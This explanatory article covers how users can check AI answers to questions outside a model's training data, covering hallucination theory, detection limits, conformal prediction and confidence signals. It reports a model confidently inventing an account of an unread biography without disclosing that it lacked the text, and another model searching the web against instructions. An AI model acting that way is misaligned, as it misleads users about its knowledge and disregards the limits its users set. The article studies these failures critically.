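# Checking AI answers to questions outside the training data

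## What it means for an answer to lie outside the training data

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of web pages, books, code, and text that people or other programs wrote for training. The pattern of text and tasks in that collection is the model's training distribution. A question lies outside the distribution to the degree that the training data contained nothing closely similar, and an "unfamiliar question" is one that lies far outside. When someone asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol, they can check the reply in a reference book. For an unfamiliar question there may be no reference book, and the person asking needs some other way to check the answer.

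A small, informal test from 2026 shows the difficulty. The tester searched a local bookshop for a book that no AI model could have read, and found a second-hand copy of *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of the man who was headmaster of Berkhamsted School from 1888 to 1910 and then became Dean of Lincoln. The print run was 2,000 copies, and the tester found no sign of a digital version. Models answered questions about Fry himself well, because scattered facts about him are online, so the tester asked about the book instead. The tester told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that they had just finished the chapter on Fry's time teaching at Durham, and asked what it made of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

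At its highest reasoning setting, the model called Winterbottom's description "slightly generous". It cited a school register that lists Fry in the cricket XI in 1869 and 1870, and attributed the supposed exaggeration to Winterbottom's admiration for his subject. The tester, who had read the book, said the model's account of the description was wrong on almost every point. At no reasoning setting did the model mention that it had no access to the text. The tester then repeated the prompt, adding a request for epistemic humility and no unsubstantiated claims. At one low-reasoning setting, the model now disclosed that it could not read the book. At the others, it gave much the same verdicts as before but added words like "tentative".

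One person ran this test, with one book, one question and one model, and nobody else graded the answers. The tester also withheld the details of the errors in order to reuse the test on later models, so anyone who wants to check the grading has to find one of the 2,000 copies. The prompt was leading, because it assumed the model could discuss the book. Even so, a user without the book could have looked up the register entry, and finding it would have made the rest of the answer look better than it was.

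### Four kinds of unfamiliar question

Rare facts are public but documented in few places. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. Somebody has written the answer down, and a patient search may find it.

Unpublished or private facts are those that a person or organisation holds but that are not on the web, such as what a company's board decided last week. Winterbottom's book is published, but no model could reach its text, so for practical purposes it belongs in this category.

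A question can also lie outside the training data because it concerns an event after the data ends. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an informal 2026 investigation by an engineer who disclaims expertise in AI research, includes a small test of such questions. With web search off, the engineer asked four models for the winning team's score in the finals of eight sports leagues, over five seasons and in two runs. For 2025, which was mostly past the end of the models' training data, Gemini 3 Flash gave an answer 69% of the time, Grok 4.2 Fast 31%, Opus 4.6 13% and ChatGPT-5-mini never. Each model got only sixteen questions about 2025, so 13% is two answers, and Opus's training data ran past the February 2025 Super Bowl. But the answers about events past the cut-off were almost all wrong, and Gemini would have given no warning to a user who did not know the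 cut-off date.

The last category is results that nobody has stated before, such as whether an open conjecture in mathematics is true or what a compound that no chemist has yet made would do to a cell. Someone must produce the evidence to check these answers, whereas a user checking a rare fact, a private fact or a recent event needs to reach a person who already knows the answer or a document that records it.

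### Why "outside" is a matter of degree

The distinction between questions inside and outside the training data is less sharp than these categories suggest. In the Fry test, some information about the man was in the training data, or at least on the web, but the book about him was not. More generally, a new question may combine parts already in the training data in a new way.

The main question in *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* was of this sort: what was the total playing time, in hours, of a league's season ending in 2023, including playoffs but not overtime? No readily available website lists that figure, but it can be worked out from ordinary facts such as the length of a match, the number of teams and games, and how the playoffs went. With web search on, 93% of the 320 answers came within 10% of the true figure and 79% within 2%. Some answers missed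 because a fact was missing. For the Finnish women's basketball league, one model did not have the number of games and guessed too high. Familiar facts help a good deal, but models sometimes combined them wrongly. For the National Football League, the best documented of the eight leagues, two models each returned, once, the total duration of the games including breaks.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, give an example at a finer grain. Their tool searches a model's training data for word-for-word matches with its output. They ran it on a correct solution to a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. One step of the solution, the calculation

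$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210$$

for the number of ways to choose four things out of ten, appeared verbatim in the training data. That doesn't show that the model copied the step, since most people would write the formula in the same way. It does show how little it settles to call a whole problem "new".

### Why a user can rarely tell

Whether a question is unfamiliar depends on what was in the training data, and most large developers don't publish that. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The two averages aren't directly comparable because the index changed its indicators and added companies, but some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed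 before. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on, so a good benchmark score may come partly from familiar questions.

California and the European Union require developers to publish summaries of what their training datasets contain (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found none of the summaries required by the EU from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although small open projects such as Apertus and SmolLM had published theirs. In late August, the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had still not published one, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

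Even full compliance with the Californian law would not help much with a case like *Doctor Fry*. The law calls for high-level summaries and does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A user could learn that a developer trained on scanned books, but not which ones.

For a few models a user can look directly. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, and OLMoTrace searches all of it: for the largest model that the tool covers, 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A search takes about four and a half seconds. The speed comes from preparing the data in advance. The developers sort every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries, so that the program can jump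 to the right place in the order without reading everything. The steps are then as follows:

1. For each starting point in the model's response, the program finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs somewhere in the training data, and drops any run that sits inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the runs that are least likely by chance, which tend to be long and to contain uncommon words. It keeps about one run for every twenty tokens of response.
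3. It fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how relevant they are to the whole exchange.

A provider could run the same search for any model, but only with access to the model's full training data, which outsiders lack for most of the models people use. The tool also finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each changed name broke the match, and for passages longer than about 15 tokens the true source no longer ranked first. So even if the tool finds no match, the training data may still have contained the material in different wording. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating matching documents as the cause of an output or as evidence for it.

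Users of closed models have to rely on proxies. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* uses the number of web search results for a topic as a proxy for its coverage in the training data. The three leagues with the fewest results also had the least accurate answers. The proxy is rough because a developer may have filtered out much of the web or licensed material that no search engine indexes. A count of pages that mention Fry also would not show whether the training data includes the text of Winterbottom's book. The engineer also suggests switching off web search and asking an easy question on the same topic whose answer the user can look up. A refusal or a wrong answer suggests thin coverage. The three least documented leagues accounted for 80% of the refusals about seasons within the training period. However, Gemini 3 Flash never declined a question about such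 a season, so a user of that model would have to check each easy answer.

Material outside a model's training data can still be available to a chatbot when it answers. Many chatbots can search the web or a document store while answering, and add what they find to the text that the model works from. A recent court case, on a claim against Google over the use of news articles, depends on the difference between this retrieval and training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, his November 2026 opinion for the EU's Court of Justice, Szpunar (2026) concluded that nothing supports the assumption that the claimant's articles went into training Google's Gemini models, but that the Gemini chatbot had presumably used them to answer users.

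Users can't always control whether a model searches the web. In the engineer's tests, Grok 4.2 Fast searched on three of its sixteen questions about 2025, despite an instruction not to. Retrieval may also find related material but miss the answer, as when GPT-5.6 Sol found the school register but not the biography.

### Calibration, discrimination and overreliance

Users who cannot see the training data might look instead at how confident the model is. The usefulness of that confidence depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability of a person or signal to score right answers higher than wrong ones, whatever the average level of confidence.

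Suppose a model answers 100 questions, attaches 70% confidence to every answer, and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A user with time to check only 30 answers can't use the confidence scores to choose which ones. Yona and colleagues give the same example with 60% in place of 70%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports similar cases in practice, on datasets where a model's confidence was much the same for right and wrong answers.

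A confidence signal can also separate right answers from wrong ones while being poorly calibrated, as *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) points out. If a signal gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, a user could sort them perfectly, even though 95% is far too high for answers that are all wrong.

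Calibration depends on which questions are included in the average. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 70% confidence, to 80 familiar questions and 20 unfamiliar ones. If it gets 65 of the familiar questions and 5 of the unfamiliar ones right, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but it is right on only 25% of the unfamiliar questions. Calibration measured mostly on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence of calibration on unfamiliar ones.

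Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer that one should have rejected or checked. A student who copied the verdict on Winterbottom into an essay would be overrelying on AI. Rejecting a right answer is also a mistake. If a user's only signal doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, trusting every answer a bit more or a bit less only trades one mistake for the other.

### True, supported or new

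Checking an answer can mean asking whether it is true, whether a source supports it, or whether it is new, and different checks help answer each question.

Evidence that doesn't require trusting the model shows most directly whether an answer is true. Examples are an experiment, a test that runs the code, an expert's check of the reasoning, and a formal proof in a language like Lean, which lets a small trusted program check every step. A confidence score or a second model's critique can be a reason to trust an answer more or less, but neither establishes whether it is true.

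Support is narrower. To check it, the user opens the cited source and sees whether it states or implies the claim. Audits of AI citations do the same on a larger scale. The source may be wrong, however, and the lack of a source doesn't count against a result that nobody has published yet. In the Fry test, the register supports the claim that Fry played cricket for the school, but only the book could support a claim about how Winterbottom described it.

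Judging whether an answer is new requires a literature search or a specialist who knows the existing work. Tracing tools can show that wording is old. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to hobbit fan fiction in the training data. A lack of matches would not show that an idea was new, because the idea may appear in other words or in a document outside the training data. Checking that an answer is correct doesn't show that it is new either, since a proof checker will accept a correct proof that was published decades ago.

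## What theory says about checking unfamiliar answers

Some wrong answers to unfamiliar questions result from how developers train models, and learning theory can give a rough estimate of how common they are. Plausible false answers of this sort are usually called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies base models, which developers have fitted to a large body of text but not yet trained to act as chatbots. It shows that a base model that fits its training text well will still produce errors, even if the text contains none.

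### Generating answers and classifying them

Their argument compares two tasks: producing a valid answer, and saying whether a given answer is valid. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts, $E$ the set of plausible but wrong ones, $p$ the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ the distribution of the model's output. Any base model can serve as a classifier, by the rule that a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Suppose someone tests this classifier on a mixture, half of it drawn from the training distribution and half of it random wrong texts, and it misclassifies a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "Is-It-Valid"). Then the share of wrong texts in the model's own output satisfies

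$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|,$$

where $A$ is the set of texts above the threshold.

The proof bounds the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Every wrong text above the threshold has a probability of more than $1/|E|$, so the fraction of wrong texts that the classifier accepts is at most the total probability the model gives those accepted texts. The classifier also rejects valid texts below the threshold. Their share of the training distribution is at most $\delta$ plus the probability the model gives to everything below the threshold. That probability is divided between wrong texts and valid ones, and the valid ones together get at most $|V|/|E|$. Adding the two bounds gives $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \le \text{err} + |V|/|E| + \delta$.

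Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone who appears nowhere in the training data, and it can't answer "I don't know". One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them. It is therefore wrong on the half of the mixture that contains correct answers, and the formula gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, which is also the error rate of a uniform guess.

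The singleton rate of a training set is the share of its statements whose question appears exactly once. It estimates how often the next statement would answer a question that isn't already in the set. Suppose the set holds ten birthday statements: four about Ana, four about Ben, one about Carla and one about Dev. Two of the ten are about people who appear only once, so the next statement has an estimated 20% chance of being about someone new. This works because if you remove one of the ten at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't mention that person. Alan Turing devised the estimator, and Kalai and Vempala first connected it to errors in language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

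Kalai and colleagues extend that result to questions and to replies of "I don't know". With $N$ training examples and singleton rate $\text{sr}$, at least 99% of the time,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With 100 million birthday statements, a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta = 0$, the two middle terms come to about 0.005 and 0.015, and the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. A matching result gives an algorithm that does no worse than about 20.1%. With only 10,000 statements, the third term alone is 0.9 and the bound is empty, so it only matters for large datasets.

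The 18% is an average over questions that are asked as often as they appear in the training data. Nearly all the errors are about people the data don't cover. If someone asked only about those people, almost every date the model gave would be wrong, and the theorem provides no way to identify those answers.

### What the bound assumes

The result covers arbitrary facts, where each correct answer is random and independent of the others, so no pattern in the data helps. Birthdays fit well, and so does much of what a private archive holds. The total playing time of a league season doesn't fit, because a model can work it out from other facts. The result also assumes error-free training data, but that assumption is harmless here because real data would probably make things worse.

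Calibration, which $\delta$ measures at a single threshold, matters more. Here it means the calibration of the probability the model gives to a text, which may differ from any confidence the chatbot states in words. Standard pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because if the model's total probability for the texts in $A$ were off, rescaling it would improve the fit. Further training can undo this. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

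A model can avoid such errors by abstaining, so they are not inevitable in a finished chatbot. A model that reproduces the data on questions it has seen and replies "I don't know" to the unseen 20% makes no errors. Its $\delta$ is 0.2, because it puts all its probability on the unseen questions into a reply that never occurs in the data, and the bound drops below zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accordingly write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the work, that aligned models should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

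Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucinations partly to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure would then expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points from answering, and should abstain. The theorem doesn't establish how much of the problem these incentives explain.

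Models can also hallucinate for reasons other than missing facts. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that when models trained to follow instructions hallucinated, they had given substantial probability to the correct concept in 16–47% of cases. This share rose with model size.

### Are all unseen statements equally doubtful?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, any model that assigns probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data doesn't remove the problem. Taken literally, this result would mean that nobody should believe an answer to an unfamiliar question.

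But the setting assumes most of that conclusion. It defines a "fact" as anything the source of the training documents could have contained, and it treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be one. It also assumes that true statements are very rare, so each unseen statement is almost certainly false. Treating unseen statements as equally likely is reasonable for birthdays, but it describes chemistry poorly, because known compounds make some untried ones much more plausible than others.

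Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, assume instead that there is a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true given the data. Among the frontier statements a model produces, the expected ratio of true to false then lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the model is expected to make between one and nine errors for every discovery.

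They also trained models on datasets with different singleton rates, in materials science and in gene regulation, and tested them on results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on data with more one-off facts gave more correct new answers. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, had found in simulations that more one-off facts also lead to more hallucinations, as the original theory predicts. The singleton rate seems to increase both, so knowing it would not help a user tell correct new answers from hallucinations. Nobody can determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a real field from the training data, either.

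### Whether a program could detect the errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a separate program could, even in principle, detect whether a chatbot produces falsehoods. Their model starts with a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector is given the list but not told which world is the real one. It receives true statements one by one, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the chatbot would produce a given statement. After each step it guesses whether the chatbot ever produces a falsehood, and it succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

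Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a list of worlds exactly when some algorithm could identify the real world from the same stream of true statements. Work by Mark Gold in the 1960s and Dana Angluin around 1980 had already shown that few lists have such an algorithm.

A small example in the spirit of Gold's shows the obstacle. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Either all of them are true, or only the first $n$ are, for some unknown $n$. The chatbot produces every one of them. The stream starts by repeating statement 1. If only statement 1 were true, the chatbot would be producing falsehoods, so the detector must eventually report errors. Once it does, the stream moves on to statement 2 and repeats that until the detector reports errors again, then does the same with statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears in the stream, so all of them are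 true and the chatbot was right throughout, yet the detector never stops raising false alarms. A detector that sees only true statements can't determine whether the remaining ones are false or just haven't come up yet.

(Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with different worlds, in which the true statements are the multiples of some unknown number $i$, and write that no detector exists there. That seems to be a slip. The greatest common divisor of the examples settles on $i$ as soon as $i$ itself appears. The theorem doesn't depend on the illustration.)

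Labelled errors change the result by making detection possible for every countable list of worlds. Suppose the stream contains every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector checks whether the chatbot would produce each statement labelled false. When it finds one the chatbot would produce, it reports errors and never has to retract that report. Any falsehood the chatbot produces will eventually appear in the stream with its label, so the detector will find it.

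Neither result is close to a user's situation. The detector judges whether a chatbot ever errs, whereas a user wants to know about one answer, and the setting has no prompts. "Eventually" may be very late, and the detector cannot tell when it has reached that point. The impossibility result assumes the least helpful stream and lists of worlds that may be far richer than any real subject, and it does not apply to a detector with extra assumptions or outside evidence. The positive result is also limited because the method never generalises from one label to another statement. It catches a false answer only when an expert has labelled that answer, and unfamiliar questions are hard to check because no such expert is available. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a practical detector would need and what happens when some labels are wrong.

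### Guarantees from past questions

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), returns a set of candidate answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It needs only a modest number of labelled answers.

Take $n$ calibration questions with known answers. Score each by how badly the model did on it, for instance as one minus the probability it gave to the right answer. Call the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and let $s_{n+1}$ be the unknown score for the right answer to a new question. Suppose the $n+1$ questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Without ties, $s_{n+1}$ is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to $n+1$. To miss the right answer at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the time, let $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th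 smallest calibration score. Then

$$\Pr(s_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The set of all answers that score $\hat q$ or less therefore contains the right one with at least that probability.

With nine calibration questions and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $k$ is 8. If the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, then $\hat q = 0.70$, and the set includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. On a new question where the model gives 0.50 to answer A, 0.35 to B and 0.15 to C, the set contains A and B.

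The guarantee from conformal prediction holds however bad the model is, because a worse model produces larger prediction sets. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) apply the same idea to long replies in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, removing claims until what remains meets a target for correctness.

The 80% guarantee depends on exchangeability, which unfamiliar questions break. Suppose the nine calibration questions were familiar, and that on unfamiliar ones the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 or more only 35% of the time (an invented figure). The sets would then contain the right answer 35% of the time instead of 80%, but the calculation would look the same. Calibration questions that were in the training data cause the same problem, because their scores are too good. Even when exchangeability holds, the 80% is an average over all questions, and the rate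 on rare ones can be much lower.

Some methods adjust for distribution shift, a difference between the calibration questions and the new ones. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration question by how much more common its kind is among the new questions. Suppose the three worst-scoring questions above are of an unfamiliar kind with weight 3, the other six have weight 1, and the new question has weight 3. The weights sum to 18, and 80% of that is 14.4. Adding up the weights from the lowest score, the total passes 14.4 only at the score of 0.90, so the set now includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.10, including answer C. If the new question is even less familiar, with weight 6, the threshold rises to 16.8, but the calibration weights total only 15. The set must then include every possible answer, which is correct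 but useless.

This repair needs the weights, some calibration questions of the new kind, and an unchanged relation between questions and right answers. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop those requirements and widen the sets after each miss and narrow them after each hit. This controls the long-run miss rate, but it requires learning the right answer after every question. It would suit forecasts of next week's demand, for example, but not questions whose right answers are never learned. Every repair I know of needs either right answers to questions of the unfamiliar kind or an assumption about how different those questions are.

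### What a passed check is worth

Most checks that people use come with no guarantee, but Bayes' rule shows how much passing a check raises the chance that an answer is right. Suppose a check accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the source is right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the check accepts 855 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 98% of the time. If the source is right 60% of the time, the check accepts 540 right answers and 160 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 77% of the time.

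| Source right before the check | Right, if the check accepts | Right, if the check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 76% |
| 60% | 77% | 20% |
| 25% | 43% | 5% |

The check adds 17 points in the second case and 3 in the first, but the accepted answers in the second case still contain about ten times as many errors. If the same chatbot answers both familiar and unfamiliar questions, trusting whatever passes the check can work well for months and then fail on the unfamiliar ones.

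Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $0.9/0.4 = 2.25$. Raising the 60% source to 98% would take a multiplier of about 33, so a check that accepts 90% of right answers could accept only about 3% of wrong ones. Passing the weaker check five times would also be enough, but only if the checks erred independently, and second opinions from similar models often don't. The check may also get worse on unfamiliar material. If it accepted 60% of wrong answers there, an accepted answer from the 60% source would be right only 69% of the time.

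The calculation starts from an estimate of how reliable the source is, and on an unfamiliar question a user can usually only guess at this. The guess matters much less if the check accepts almost no wrong answers.

### When checking is easier than producing

Factoring is a problem whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work by hand, but confirming that $83 \times 97 = 8{,}051$ takes a minute. The gap grows with the size of the number. In 2020, a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit challenge number, using computing time equivalent to about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second. This check works no matter who found the factors or how unfamiliar the number is.

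NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve, though nobody has proved it. A "no" often has no known short proof. For example, it is easy to confirm that a delivery route is under 1,000 km by adding up the distances, but no known method of proving that no such route exists gives a comparably short proof for every map. A user who asks for the shortest route can check that the proposed one is valid without learning whether it is the shortest.

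Factual answers can also be easier to check than to find if they come with a pointer to a source. Finding out which station first showed *To Serve and Protect* may take a long search, but if the answer points to the right page of an old TV listing, a reader can check it quickly. Without the pointer, the reader has to repeat the search.

Open-ended judgements may be almost as hard to check as to make. To check whether Winterbottom was generous about Fry's cricket, one needs the book and some knowledge of school cricket in the 1860s, which is about what one would need to answer the question. Whether a proposed housing policy would work is even harder to check, since the evidence may take years to arrive and people may disagree about what counts as working. Splitting such an answer into smaller claims helps with the claims that can be checked, and formal methods help only where someone can state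 the claim precisely.

Kalai and colleagues show that generating valid answers is harder than classifying them, because a good generator can be turned into a good classifier. Their result doesn't give someone who lacks the information an easy way to classify answers. For a birthday that wasn't in the training data, neither task can be done reliably. Decryption, their example of a computationally hard question, is similar. With a good secret-key cipher, a person without the key can't produce the message or tell a correct decryption from another plausible one.

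### Choosing between experts without being one

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who can't assess the subject directly could have good reason to believe one of two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence, and each has some counterpart for AI answers.

The novice can listen to the experts' arguments. Many of the premises are "esoteric", Goldman's word for statements that only specialists can assess, but a novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps avoiding them. With an AI answer, the novice can examine the model's explanation and its replies to follow-up questions. These seem to be weaker evidence than a human expert's arguments, because a chatbot easily produces a fluent reply to nearly any objection, whether or not its answer is right.

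Of the sources of evidence, Goldman examines agreement from other experts most closely. If expert X believes a claim, a second person's agreement adds support only if that person was more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. A disciple who accepts whatever X says is certain to agree either way, so the disciple's agreement adds nothing. The same goes for a second chatbot that has learned the same mistake from the same web pages, and for a website that copied its text from the first chatbot.

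A novice can also look at credentials, which are in effect appraisals by other experts. For models, the equivalents are benchmark scores and outside audits. But as already described, companies rarely disclose how far the test questions overlap with the training data, and accuracy scores favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave wrong answers to more than three quarters of the questions. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. A user who wants to know when to believe an answer would be better off with GPT-5-mini, despite its slightly lower accuracy score.

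Interests and biases can also skew a model's answers. The developer has a commercial interest in answers that users like, and if training rewarded guessing, the model will be biased towards giving an answer rather than none. Comparing models from rival companies doesn't remove a bias that they all share. Goldman makes the same point about biases shared by an entire community of experts.

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse but can watch the sky on the day, when the esoteric claim becomes one that anyone can observe. Similarly, a user can test an AI model on questions whose answers they can look up or will soon learn. This is probably the most useful of the five kinds of evidence for AI as well, but exchangeability is a problem again, because questions with answers to look up are comparatively familiar.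 Human expertise also tends to extend to neighbouring questions, and people have some feel for how it does so, but they have had less practice at judging this with models.

David Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, objects to the argument about agreement because followers who believe everything an expert says may have chosen the expert well, in which case their number is some evidence. This seems right, but we then need to know how the followers chose. Agreement among ten apps that run on the same model might be some evidence if each developer had tested the model on the relevant kind of question, but very little if they chose it for its price.

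Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman about novices. She argues that an ordinary person with web access can judge who is qualified, who has been honest and where the consensus lies. Her main case is climate science, which has decades of published work and a large community of specialists. A question that nobody has studied has no consensus to find, so her criteria can at best help a novice identify whom to ask.

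C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) describes subjects in which people need expertise to recognise an expert, because beginners have no test like checking an eclipse prediction. Nguyen argues that a beginner with poor judgement in such a subject may pick poor advisers, who then make that judgement worse. His main examples are moral and aesthetic questions. A user would face the same problem in judging a chatbot's reading of an unpublished poem, but not in checking its factorisation of a large number, even if they knew little number theory.

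## Do a model's confidence signals hold on unfamiliar questions?

A user who can't judge an answer and has no expert to ask can still look at how sure the model seems to be. Researchers have tested five kinds of confidence signal, and most separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance on ordinary trivia and exam questions. Far fewer studies have tested them on rare, recent or new questions, where they mostly do worse.

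Two scores come up throughout this research. AUROC measures discrimination, as the chance that a signal scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect signal gets 1. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

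### The five signals and who can obtain them

| Signal | What it takes | Can a chatbot user get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability the model gave to each token it wrote | No, though some developers provide it to programmers |
| Stated confidence | One more line in the prompt | Yes |
| True-or-false judgement | A follow-up question about the answer | Only the word "yes" or "no", not its probability |
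| Repeated sampling | Several answers to the same question | Yes, by hand |
| Activation classifier | The model's internal numbers, and many answers already marked right or wrong | No |

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The simplest token-probability score multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a score of 0.68. Long answers therefore tend to score low even when they are right, and so do answers that the model could word in several ways. For multiple-choice questions, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides the score of the chosen option by the total for all the options. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.30, the other options 0.20 between them, and the remaining 0.50 to openings such as "The". Dividing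 0.30 by the options' total of 0.50 gives a confidence of 0.60 in A.

Anyone who runs an open model can read these probabilities, but access for closed models depends on the developer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) obtained them from OpenAI's programming interface for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5.

A user can get a stated confidence by asking the model for a number from 0 to 100%. The model generates this number as text, so it may not match the token probabilities. On one set of medical questions in the same study, a small Llama 3 model stated an average confidence of 97%, while its token probabilities implied 28%.

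For the true-or-false judgement, the model marks its own answer. Xie and colleagues show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and compute

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

from the probabilities of the first token of the reply. A chatbot user sees only the word. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, provide figures for working out how much that word is worth. They gave Google's open model Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions, and it got 75.5% of them right. When they asked it to verify its answers, it confirmed 98% of the right ones, but also 68% of the wrong ones. A "yes" therefore raises the chance that an answer is right from 75.5% to about 82%, whereas after a "no" the answer is wrong about 84% of the time. If the same rates held on questions that the model gets right only 25% of the time, a "yes"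 would raise the chance to just 32%.

An activation classifier is a simple classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right or wrong. It uses activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at every token. Researchers fit the classifier to activations from many answers already marked right or wrong, and can then apply it to new answers.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

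A consistency signal measures how much a model's answers vary when someone asks the same question repeatedly. The best-known one is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, say ten, with the random element in its choice of tokens switched on.
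2. Compare the answers in pairs, usually with a second program. Two answers have the same meaning if each one implies the other. "10 cents" and "$0.10" belong together, to take an example from Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*
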